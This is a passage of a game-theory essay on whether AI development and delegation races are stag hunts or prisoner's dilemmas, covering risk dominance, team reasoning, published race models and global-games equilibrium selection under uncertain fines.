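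For the two strategies compared here, risk dominance requires δ to exceed 1 − (R − P)/(T − S). If S in the standard example fell from 0 to −3, the usual threshold would stay at 1/3, but this one would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) instead derives a threshold from a set of axioms, and it is also strictly above the usual one. Laboratory evidence is consistent with a higher threshold. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) finds high rates of cooperation only where cooperation is very robust to strategic uncertainty.

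Slow detection widens the gap between the δ at which restraint becomes an equilibrium and the δ at which it becomes risk dominant. If a firm takes two rounds to notice that its rival has dropped review, restraint is an equilibrium from δ = 0.58 but risk dominant only above 0.77. Slow detection is a particular concern with delegation because an outsider cannot easily see whether a person still approves an AI agent's work.

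### Should rational players pick the better equilibrium?

Under the fine of 1.2, each firm gets 4 if both show restraint and 0.8 if both race, and both firms know this. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a stag hunt, the restraint equilibrium is always payoff dominant, but this does not guarantee that two rational firms will choose it.

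Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory uses both payoff dominance and risk dominance, and gives priority to payoff dominance where the two conflict, because they argued that rational players can rely on one another's collective rationality. But they had doubts, because the game theorist Robert Aumann had pointed out that in a stag hunt like this one, a player wants the other to cooperate whatever it intends to do itself, so its assurances carry no information. In a postscript, which van Damme quotes, Harsanyi and Selten concede that players will not generally reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless payoff dominance is part of their idea of rationality "from the very beginning".

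Harsanyi later stopped giving priority to the equilibrium that is better for everybody, and Gold and Colman report that Aumann's argument persuaded him. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable one. He no longer treats how much better an equilibrium is for everybody as a separate reason to choose it.

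Another weakness of payoff dominance as advice to a single firm is that it favors restraint equally at fines of 1.01 and 1.99. At the lower fine, the firm has to be 99% sure that its rival will show restraint for restraint to be the better bet, while at the higher fine it has to be only 1% sure.

Its defenders could reply that both firms will be sure, because both can see which equilibrium is better. The philosopher Gilbert (1989) rejects a general form of this reply. She argues that even if one combination of actions plainly stands out, rationality does not require anyone to do their part in it. In her view, people do follow what stands out, and it is lucky that they do, but they don't arrive at it by reasoning.

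The difficulty is easiest to see in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Neither player can gain by switching to low when the other chooses high, and neither choice guarantees a payoff. In experiments, nearly everyone chooses high. Yet, as Gold and Colman explain, each player has a reason to choose high only if the other will, so the reasoning is circular. Knowing that high is better for both doesn't resolve this, because each player controls only their own choice.

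The accounting firms face the same circularity. Firm A should restrain if it expects B to restrain and race if it expects B to race, but B's choice depends in the same way on what it expects from A. Rationality and shared knowledge of the payoffs are therefore not enough to select either outcome, and a theory that selects one has to add an assumption. Harsanyi and Selten's even-odds reasoning adds one about the firms' initial beliefs.

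Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, try to escape the circle by arguing that players can converge on the best solution without considering what the others believe. They support this with a commonsense principle about which information is relevant. Their answer is attractive for Hi-Lo but harder to apply to competing firms, which usually do have information about each other, such as release schedules, job advertisements and past conduct. A firm that ignored good evidence that its rival had dropped review would end up with a payoff of 0.

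### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a different reply, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other is likely to do?" It finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and does its part. In the stag hunt, that combination is joint restraint, so each firm restrains itself.

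*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) sets out the argument's premises. Each member thinks of the group as a single agent and wants it to do as well as possible, and one combination of actions is uniquely best for the group. All of this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The argument avoids circularity because its conclusion, "I should do my part", does not depend on first expecting the others to do theirs.

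Team reasoning is more than goodwill towards a rival. Suppose each firm in the standard example gives weight w to its rival's payoff and 1 − w to its own. A lone racer then values its outcome at 5 − 5w and a lone restrainer at 5w, just as if the racer had to pay the restrainer compensation of 5w. A weight between 0.2 and 0.4 creates a stag hunt, and only a weight above 0.4 removes the racing equilibrium. With some other payoffs, even equal concern for both firms doesn't remove it. In Gold and Sugden's example, T = 10, R = 8, P = 6 and S = 0. If both players care only about the average payoff, joint restraint is worth 8 to each, joint racing 6, and a mismatch 5, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. Gold and Colman observe that most proposed solutions to the prisoner's dilemma have this defect.

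How much a team reasoner must assume about the other player depends on the version. Bacharach's allows for doubt. Each player thinks in terms of "we" with some probability ω, and otherwise reasons as an individual and races. In Gold and Sugden's example, the plan "restrain if you think as part of the team" gives the pair an average of

8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²

When ω is above 1/2, this exceeds the 6 from joint racing. So restraint again requires confidence in the rival, this time in how the rival thinks.

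In the standard example, a firm that cares about the average payoff should restrain even if it is certain that its rival will race. The two firms average 2.5 if one restrains and the other races, compared with 2 if both race. But the firm that restrains gets 0, which few companies would accept because their directors would have trouble justifying it to shareholders.

Bacharach considers thinking as "we" a matter of psychology. He expects it to come easily where people see a common interest, though the thought that the other player might double-cross them can block it. A fine above 1 should help, since a firm then gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival. But accounting firms still compete for the same customers, and the theory does not require them to see themselves as a team. Gold and Colman note that neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks rationality can settle whether to identify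 with a group. A firm that sees only its own interests is therefore not making a reasoning error. The start-up team in Hila's model, whose members want the same product to succeed, fits the theory far better than two companies do.

The assumption is even weaker among military rivals. A defence ministry deciding whether a person must approve each strike is preparing for a possible war with the state it would have to regard as a teammate. Its officials may well see that both sides would be safer if both kept the approval step, but their job includes planning for a double-cross.

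States that are good at thinking as a group may do so with their allies, against everyone else. In a game Van Damme describes, three players get 2 each if all follow a joint plan and 1 each if the third player opts out. Once the third has committed to the plan, the other two can switch to an arrangement that gives them 3 each and leaves the third with nothing.

Sugden's version requires more assurance, because a player does its part only if it has reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept the same objective and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only once enough other states have ratified it. The assurance can come from public commitments or long experience of a practice that people generally follow.

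Competitors could meet this condition without caring about each other, and no firm has to knowingly accept a payoff of 0. But a firm with that much assurance already puts the probability that its rival will restrain above p*, so in a stag hunt self-interest would lead it to restrain anyway. Both kinds of reasoner lack evidence about the other side at the start.

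## Are AI races already stag hunts?

Several recent models address whether shared danger has already turned AI races into stag hunts, without any fine or contract. All cover the development race, mostly between the United States and China. They differ on how the danger affects a player whose rival is already racing.

### The chance of doom and the fear of losing

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds one, nothing happens and both get 0. The side that gets there first wins W if it keeps control of its AI, and the other side gets L, which the post sets at −W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides then get the doom payoff D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. The payoffs are

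- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = qD
- S = −(1 − q)W + qD

A side whose rival builds should build too, because P exceeds S by (1 − q)W. A side whose rival pauses should pause as well if T is below 0, which happens when

q > W / (W + |D|)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10% and a stag hunt when q is above it. The threshold is 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The author considers nine a conservative figure and notes that some company leaders put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement not to build should be possible. One reader objects in a comment that winning may be worth much more to the people who decide, since they could hope to escape ageing and death. That would raise the threshold.

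The post does not cover how confident a side must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Applying the formula for this critical belief to the post's model gives p* = (1 − q)W / (q|D|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, p* is 100% when the chance of doom, q, is 10%, and 63% when q is 15%. Restraint becomes risk dominant only when q exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 12% is in a stag hunt, but should race unless they are more than 81% sure that the other side will pause.

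L does not affect the first threshold, so a greater fear of losing never turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make restraint riskier. For any L, restraint is risk dominant when q|D| > (1 − q)(3W − L)/2. The table keeps |D| at 9W.

| How bad losing is | Stag hunt above | Restraint risk dominant above | Critical belief at q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = −W | 10% | 18% | 44% |
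| L = −3W | 10% | 25% | 62% |
| L = −9W (as bad as doom) | 10% | 40% | 80% |

The post partly replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back while its rival succeeds has lost for good. This is wrong about whether restraint can be an equilibrium for anyone who thinks doom is much worse than winning is good, but it is closer to the truth about whether restraint is a good bet. A government that sees defeat as no better than doom should restrain at even odds only if q is at least 40%.

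The model also assumes that the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do, since only the winner's AI matters. The author concedes in a comment that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, restraint might become the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose each AI built has an independent chance q of causing doom, so that the risk when both build is 1 − (1 − q)². With L = −W, restraint is then dominant once q exceeds W/|D|, or 11% in the example. The stag hunt would exist only between 10% and 11%, so the model's result depends heavily on whether a second racer adds to the danger.

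### The race between states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that cannot stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will reach AGI first, and it gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below 1/2, of being first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

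Accelerating improves a country's expected share of the prizes by

G = (1/2 − x)(A − B)

whatever its rival does. A country that accelerates alone gains G but brings on a cost of c that it would otherwise have avoided. A country whose rival accelerates pays c in any case, so it gains G by accelerating too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below G and a stag hunt if c is above G. In a stag hunt the critical belief is G/c, although Abraham and colleagues do not put it this way. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, G is 2. A cost of 3 creates a stag hunt in which a country must be 67% sure of its rival, and the cost must exceed 4 before restraint is risk dominant. No cost, however large, removes the racing equilibrium.

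The model assumes that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards. If one country thought that c was below G, it would accelerate whatever the other did, and the other should then accelerate too, however worried it was. A stag hunt requires both countries to be worried enough, so the less worried one can decide the outcome.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race last many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with probability h, and until then the countries earn interim returns: C each if both restrain, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace, restraint is an equilibrium when

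h(G − c) < (1 − h)(C − F)

With G = 2 and c = 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If h is 10%, restraint becomes an equilibrium once the steady pace yields 0.12 more per round than accelerating alone. In a delegation race, accelerating alone probably yields more than the steady pace, because a firm that drops human review saves time and wages from the first day.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

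Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They grant the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing very dangerous even for the state that wins. A rival that expects to be dominated may attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a great power's military could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. And the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly in the racers' own selfish interest.

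These dangers affect the type of game because they fall on a state that races alone, which lowers T. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0, so the critical belief is only 11%. They infer that verification of a treaty need not be close to perfect, because the required confidence falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. But harm that lowers P and S equally also widens that gap without changing the critical belief.

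Another of their examples implies a much higher figure. The United States expects to keep control of a superintelligence with 90% probability, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers losing control as bad as being dominated by China. It therefore builds, since a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If the dangers of war and a coup raised the total risk of racing to 30%, it would still have to be more than 70% sure. The trust dilemma may be real, but these figures leave much less room for imperfect verification than the 11% figure does.

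In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) move from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt by revising the payoffs. They start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume, which are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The catastrophic risks of a race reduce P to 1. T falls to 3 because winning may not bring domination. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead may not be enough. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But T now equals R, so a state loses nothing by racing when its rival restrains, and it still gains 1 by racing when its rival races. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but this tie is part of the order. T would have to fall below R to produce a stag hunt.

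Their better argument concerns a rival that seems bound to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race, but they deny that any state has that certainty. A state that races may convince its rival to do the same, whereas deterrence and offers of cooperation may hold the rival back. The belief that a rival will race can therefore be self-fulfilling.

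### When the rival will build anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous catastrophe would deter nobody. The first player to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I. With probability a the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the leader gets a prize worth V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss K. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

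- leader: aV − (1 − a)K − I
- follower: −(1 − a)K

The loss K appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player therefore prefers leading to following whenever V exceeds I/a, however large K is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − a)K)/a. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a = 0.8, I = 8 and K = 100, the region runs from V = 10 to V = 35. Doubling K to 200 raises the upper end to 60 and leaves the lower end at 10.

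This cancellation involves P and S. A follower held back while its rival built, so it receives S, and Tan asks only whether it would have done better to build, which would have given it P. The answer would be the same in the two stag hunts above, where qD and c also drop out of P − S. Tan leaves out R, the payoff if neither side deploys. Tan acknowledges this difference from Abraham and colleagues, who describe the choice before a race begins. In Tan's model, the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default.

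Suppose the example also allows joint restraint, worth 0 to each player. If V = 20 and each player is equally likely to deploy first when both race, then T = −12, R = 0, P = −16 and S = −20, which is a stag hunt. Tan's suicide region is exactly the range of V in which the game is a stag hunt, since nobody wants to lead when V is below 10, and leading alone beats joint restraint when V is above 35. At V = 20 the critical belief is 25%, and doubling K reduces it to 11%. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter a player whose rival is certain to build, but it makes restraint more attractive to a player who thinks the rival might stop.

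The calculation changes if each player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If each expects its own system to be aligned with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, following is worth −30 instead of −20, and the critical belief rises from 25% to 43%. Tan calls the extra incentive to lead the "saviour premium". It grows with K, so the players who worry most about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to build first.

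Tan proposes private liability, which makes leading more expensive, and sharing the prize, which makes following less bad. If the follower received 40% of the prize, V would have to exceed 50, rather than 10, before anyone preferred to lead. Sharing the prize this way would remove the racing equilibrium at V = 20, whereas a larger catastrophe would not.

### A leader that can lower the risk

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also study a catastrophe that hits both players, but in their model the risk depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm that pauses can resume later, whereas stopping is irreversible in their *Racing to Ruin*. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness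 of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good, and the rate at which this happens does not fall, and may rise, as the distance grows. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

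exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0

Each firm's profits grow as it advances and shrink as its rival advances, but both firms' profits grow if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r and count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, which is the form restraint takes here, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to slow down and wait for it. When the firms are level on the safety threshold, they advance along it together at speed g, without risk. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold, and is the best response from every position, including those the firms never reach.

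The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk. In the main example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both |
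| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

A firm that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, and joint racing is better only if this extra growth outweighs the danger. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 1.0, by slowing down, and the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits either way. The effective hazard in the example is 0.9, which is high enough to make joint pacing better than joint racing but too low to make a leader slow down alone. From a level start on the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and joint racing 0.3448, per unit of the initial profit rate.

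Now suppose one firm is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival has 0.10. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too. The leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. Pacing is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader does not slow down.

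The difference is only about 1.5%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the same slowdown has a value of 0.3699 if the rival joins in after catching up. If the leader thinks the rival will either join in or race forever, it should try slowing down once it thinks the chance of the rival joining in is above about 17%. The leader loses little if the attempt fails, because it can see what its rival does and start racing again.

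Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so even there they are not in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The temptation to cheat is missing because each firm sees the other's speed and responds immediately, so a firm that breaks away from joint pacing starts a joint race without first gaining a lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk can break the racing equilibrium because the leader's own position determines the danger. As long as a firm is ahead, slowing down makes both firms safer even if its rival keeps racing. Above the upper cutoff, this safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, so racing at full speed from every position is no longer an equilibrium. In the static models, one racing side is enough to create the whole danger, so a side whose rival races cannot reduce it by holding back.

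This depends on one firm being ahead. If two tied firms are racing and one slows down, the other sets the pace and the danger stays the same, as in Tan's model. The racing equilibrium fails above the upper cutoff only because Markov perfection also requires strategies to be optimal in positions where one firm leads. Under the weaker requirement of a Nash equilibrium, two tied firms can still race at any level of risk.

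Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if risk rises in proportion to how far capabilities exceed the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, existing systems stay dangerous throughout a long pause, and a leader may prefer to race forever.

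When firms observe each other's progress only after a delay, they are again tempted to cheat. In another version of the model, firms develop their systems internally, and a rival sees new capabilities only when a firm deploys them after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts.

- Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag.
- Above the lower cutoff, if the disaster rate always stays below the upper one, joint pacing is an equilibrium only up to some maximum lag.
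- If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is an equilibrium at every lag.

Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium in all three cases. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, the maximum lag is 0.61 units of time. A firm that raced in secret for that long would be earning 84% more than under joint pacing by the time its rival's response reached the market. Pacing could therefore survive some secrecy, though these numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real market.

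### Who bears the harm of delegation?

In all these models, a single racer can ruin everyone, including itself. But when a firm drops human review from its software updates or loan decisions, the damage usually builds up as more firms do the same, which makes the racing equilibrium easier to remove. Most of the damage also usually falls on other people, which makes a stag hunt less likely.

Suppose racing in the standard example causes additional harm to both firms. If one racer is enough to cause the whole harm c, then T, P and S all fall by c. If each racer adds its own harm d to both firms, T and S fall by d and P falls by 2d.

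| Harm to each firm | Restraint is an equilibrium if | Racing is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|
| c, from one racer or two | c ≥ 1 | Always |
| d from each racer | d ≥ 1 | d ≤ 2 |

If one racer is enough to cause all the harm, the harm is avoided only when everyone holds back, so it works like a bonus for joint restraint. If each racer adds to the harm, it works like a fine on every racer. Unreviewed delegation is probably closer to a fine, because one firm's unchecked errors add to another's. Tan's cancellation then fails, because a firm that keeps its reviewers prevents the harm it would have caused, even if its rival has dropped review.

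But d is only the part of the harm that returns to the firm that caused it. The rest falls on customers, workers and other businesses. In a game where joint restraint is worth 4 to each firm, a firm that bears 2% of the harm it causes has to cause more than 50 units before restraint becomes an equilibrium, and more than 100 before racing stops being one. Delay raises these thresholds. At a discount rate of 10% a year, harm that arrives after 20 years counts for about 15% of its size, so the first threshold rises from 50 to more than 330. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is both slow and widely shared, so it could be enormous and still leave two competing firms in a prisoner's dilemma, unless liability or a similar device makes the firm that causes the harm pay for it.

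Two states could be in a stag hunt over how much to delegate while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that cares about its citizens' jobs and political influence bears far more of the harm from gradual loss of control than any one company does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this loss of control among the dangers that make racing unattractive to a state.

Few firms that delegate decisions to AI are in the position of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The danger from delegation depends on how many decisions across the economy go unreviewed, and one firm usually accounts for a small part of them. A dominant payment network or cloud provider might be an exception. If its own unreviewed changes were the main threat to a system that it and its competitors all depend on, it could have reason to keep its reviewers even if smaller rivals dropped theirs.

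Others would also struggle to see that it had done so. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence because building it would require huge data centres that other states could observe. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, since military and civilian uses look alike and AI will be used throughout society. Both problems also apply to ordinary delegated decisions.

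The development models fit best where a single delegated decision could immediately ruin whoever delegated it. If two nuclear powers each let AI systems order a launch without human approval, one false alarm could destroy both. Each state would bear a huge share of the harm from its own system, and each system would add its own chance of error. Keeping human approval could then be better for a state even if its rival had given it up, as in the version of the LessWrong model with independent risks.

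## Why can slight uncertainty about payoffs select racing?

The examples so far assume that firms and states know their payoffs exactly, but real competitors would have to estimate them. Each accounting firm relies on its own lawyers to judge how often a regulator will inspect, how a court will interpret a new rule and what a violation will cost, and the two firms' estimates will differ slightly.

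*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies "global games", in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. It shows that with two players and two actions, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action (the one that is best against a rival equally likely to take either action) once the errors are small enough. This leaves only one equilibrium, often the one in which both players race. The result is general, so it applies to delegation and development races whenever the players privately estimate something that affects their payoffs.

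### Two estimates of the same fine

In the standard example with a fine f on every firm that races, the game is a stag hunt when f is between 1 and 2. Suppose the fine could be anything from 0 to 3, with every value equally likely, and each firm has only an estimate of it. Each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the two errors are independent, and both firms know all this.

Compared with racing, restraint brings a firm f − 1 if its rival restrains and f − 2 if its rival races. A firm with an estimate of x, which thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, therefore gains on average

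x − 2 + p

by restraining. If its estimate is below 1, this is negative even when p is 1, so the firm races whatever it believes about its rival.

A firm with an estimate of 1.05 would restrain if it were sure its rival would too. But there is a 28% chance that the rival's estimate is below 1, in which case the rival will race. The probability p that the rival restrains is therefore at most 0.72, so restraint loses at least 0.23 on average and the firm races. The same argument applies to every estimate up to 1.107. A firm with an estimate just above 1.107 can work this out, and it races too because its rival's estimate may be just below 1.107.

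The reasoning also works downward from high estimates. A firm with an estimate above 2 restrains whatever it believes about its rival. A firm with an estimate of 1.95 sees a 28% chance that its rival's estimate is above 2, which is enough to make restraint the better choice.

| Rounds of reasoning | A firm races if its estimate is below | A firm restrains if its estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
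| 1 | 1.107 | 1.893 |
| 2 | 1.186 | 1.814 |
| 3 | 1.245 | 1.755 |
| 5 | 1.330 | 1.670 |
| 10 | 1.435 | 1.565 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two boundaries meet at 1.5. A firm whose estimate is exactly on the shared boundary thinks its rival is equally likely to be on either side, so p is 1/2, and x − 2 + 1/2 is zero at x = 1.5. Smaller errors don't move this boundary, but it takes more rounds to reach it.

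If the true fine is 1.3, both estimates are between 1.2 and 1.4. Each firm knows that the fine is above 1, so joint restraint is an equilibrium. Both firms still race, and each gets 0.7 instead of 4. If firm A's estimate is 1.3, it knows that B's could be as low as 1.1. A firm with an estimate of 1.1 has to allow for a rival with an estimate of 0.9, which would race whatever the other firm did. With errors of at most 0.01, this chain of reasoning has more steps but leads to the same result.

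This also partly answers Gold and Colman's objection that a firm should not give even odds to the choices of a rival who is also reasoning. Here the even odds follow from the firms' information, and only a firm whose estimate is exactly on the boundary gives them. A firm with an estimate of 1.3 is correctly certain that its rival will race.

### A hundred confirmations

The firms could try to solve the problem by sharing what they know about the payoffs. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows why this may fail. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* gives a version of the game that translates directly into the standard example.

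The fine is either 0.6 or 1.4, with equal probability, and only firm A learns which. If it is 1.4, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each firm then sees how many messages its own computer has handled and chooses whether to race.

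1. If the fine is 0.6, A races, because racing is dominant.
2. If B receives nothing, either the fine is 0.6 (probability 1/2) or it is 1.4 and the first message got lost (probability 1/4). B is therefore 2/3 sure that A is racing, and races.
3. If A sends a message and hears nothing back, either its message got lost or B's reply did. The first is twice as likely, so A is 2/3 sure that B received nothing and will race. A knows that the fine is 1.4, at which it needs to be 60% sure of B. It can be at most 33% sure, so it races.
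4. If B receives one message and hears nothing after its reply, it is in the same position, and so is each firm at every later stage.

Both firms race even after a hundred messages, when each knows that the fine is 1.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. Common knowledge requires every level, and an exchange in which messages can get lost always stops after a finite number of them. A more reliable network doesn't help, because even if only one message in a thousand gets lost, a firm that hears nothing more thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message went missing, so it cannot reach 60%. An announcement that each firm sees the other receive avoids the problem, because it makes the fine common knowledge at once.

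### When other doubts select restraint

Weinstein and Yildiz then change the alternative to a fine of 1.4 from 0.6 to 2.2. Firm A restrains if the fine is 2.2, B restrains if it receives no message, and the same step-by-step reasoning as before leads both firms to restrain after any number of messages. In both versions, two firms that have exchanged a hundred messages know the fine is 1.4 and have almost the same beliefs about each other, but their choice depends on the alternative fine, which both have ruled out.

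Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is general. An action is rationalizable if a player could choose it when all players are rational and this is common knowledge. When a player has several rationalizable actions, for each of them there is some tiny change in beliefs about beliefs that makes it the only rationalizable one. The only predictions that hold under every such change are those where just one action was rationalizable to begin with, so no selection theory is needed. In the game with the fine, these are racing when the fine is below 1 and restraint when it is above 2.

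There is still some reason to treat risk dominance as special. At a fine of 1.4, the version that selects racing works at any rate of message loss, while the version that selects restraint works only if more than a third of messages get lost. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that if nearby models must also give the alternative fine a small prior probability, some select the risk-dominant action but none select the other.

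Penta (2013) objects that the theorem drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. With fines, some of that common knowledge would weaken the case for restraint. Carlsson and van Damme's argument requires a fine above 2 to be conceivable, because only then would a firm restrain whatever its rival did. If everyone knows that no firm could pay that much, the argument cannot start from high fines and work down. Racing is then the only rational choice for fines below 1.5, while both equilibria survive above it.

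A bonus for joint restraint has the same weakness, since no bonus makes restraint worthwhile against a rival who races. Small private errors about the bonus's size rule out restraint when the bonus is below 3, but they never rule out racing, however large it is. Errors about the danger have the same effect in the LessWrong model of the development race. In the example where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, two governments that each privately estimated the chance of doom at about 15% would know they were in a stag hunt. They would still race, because restraint is risk dominant only when that chance is above 18%.

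### Fear as a separate motive

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies the method to armed conflict. In each period, two groups choose between peace and a surprise attack, and the first attack starts a war. The groups have slightly different information about the value of peace. Let R be the value of lasting peace, T the value of attacking a peaceful rival, P the value of a simultaneous attack and S the value of being attacked while peaceful.

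They distinguish a predatory motive for war, T − R, from a preemptive one, P − S. If the payoffs are common knowledge, peace is an equilibrium whenever the predatory motive is zero or negative, and the size of S makes no difference. With small private errors, peace between equally armed groups survives only if

(T − R) + (P − S) < 0

so the cost of being attacked while peaceful matters even when the errors are tiny and such an attack almost never happens. Attacking always remains an equilibrium in their model, because P is always above S.

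More weapons can therefore make peace less stable even though they make war less tempting. Suppose T = 3.5, R = 4, P = 0.4 and S = 0. The predatory motive (T − R) is −0.5 and the preemptive motive (P − S) is 0.4. Their sum is −0.1, so peace survives. Now suppose deadlier weapons reduce T and P by 0.5 each, and reduce S, the payoff to the victim of a surprise attack, by 1.5. The predatory motive falls to −1, but the preemptive motive rises to 1.4. Their sum is now 0.4, so peace no longer survives. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that very destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, typically deter war, whereas intermediate ones, such as semi-automatic guns, may destabilise peace.

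They reach a similar conclusion about peacekeepers who arrive late. If everyone knows the payoffs, expected intervention makes war more likely, because the prospect of a long conflict no longer deters an attacker. But it can make peace more likely when each group observes the payoffs with a private error, because a group that expects help has less reason to strike first.

The closest case in delegation is two armed forces deciding whether a person must approve each strike. Faster autonomous weapons could lead both to drop approval, even if this makes war worse for both, when a side that waits for a human while the other doesn't would lose the most. For the accounting firms, the result is a reason to help a firm that keeps its reviewers and loses customers to a rival.

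### Vague and published rules

When an enforcement rule is vague, each firm has little more than its own estimate to go on, as in the situation Carlsson and van Damme describe. If a regulator set a fine of 1.3 because it calculated that this was enough to support restraint, both firms would then race. The fine would have to be above 1.5 to prevent this.

Publishing an estimate of the fine changes the result, because each firm knows that its rival has read the same figure. Weinstein and Yildiz discuss an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which players have both public and private information. Applied to the fine, suppose the regulator's published figure y has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.2 and each firm's private estimate has one of 0.1, with normally distributed errors. Each firm combines the two into a best estimate, and restrains if this exceeds a boundary m that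 solves

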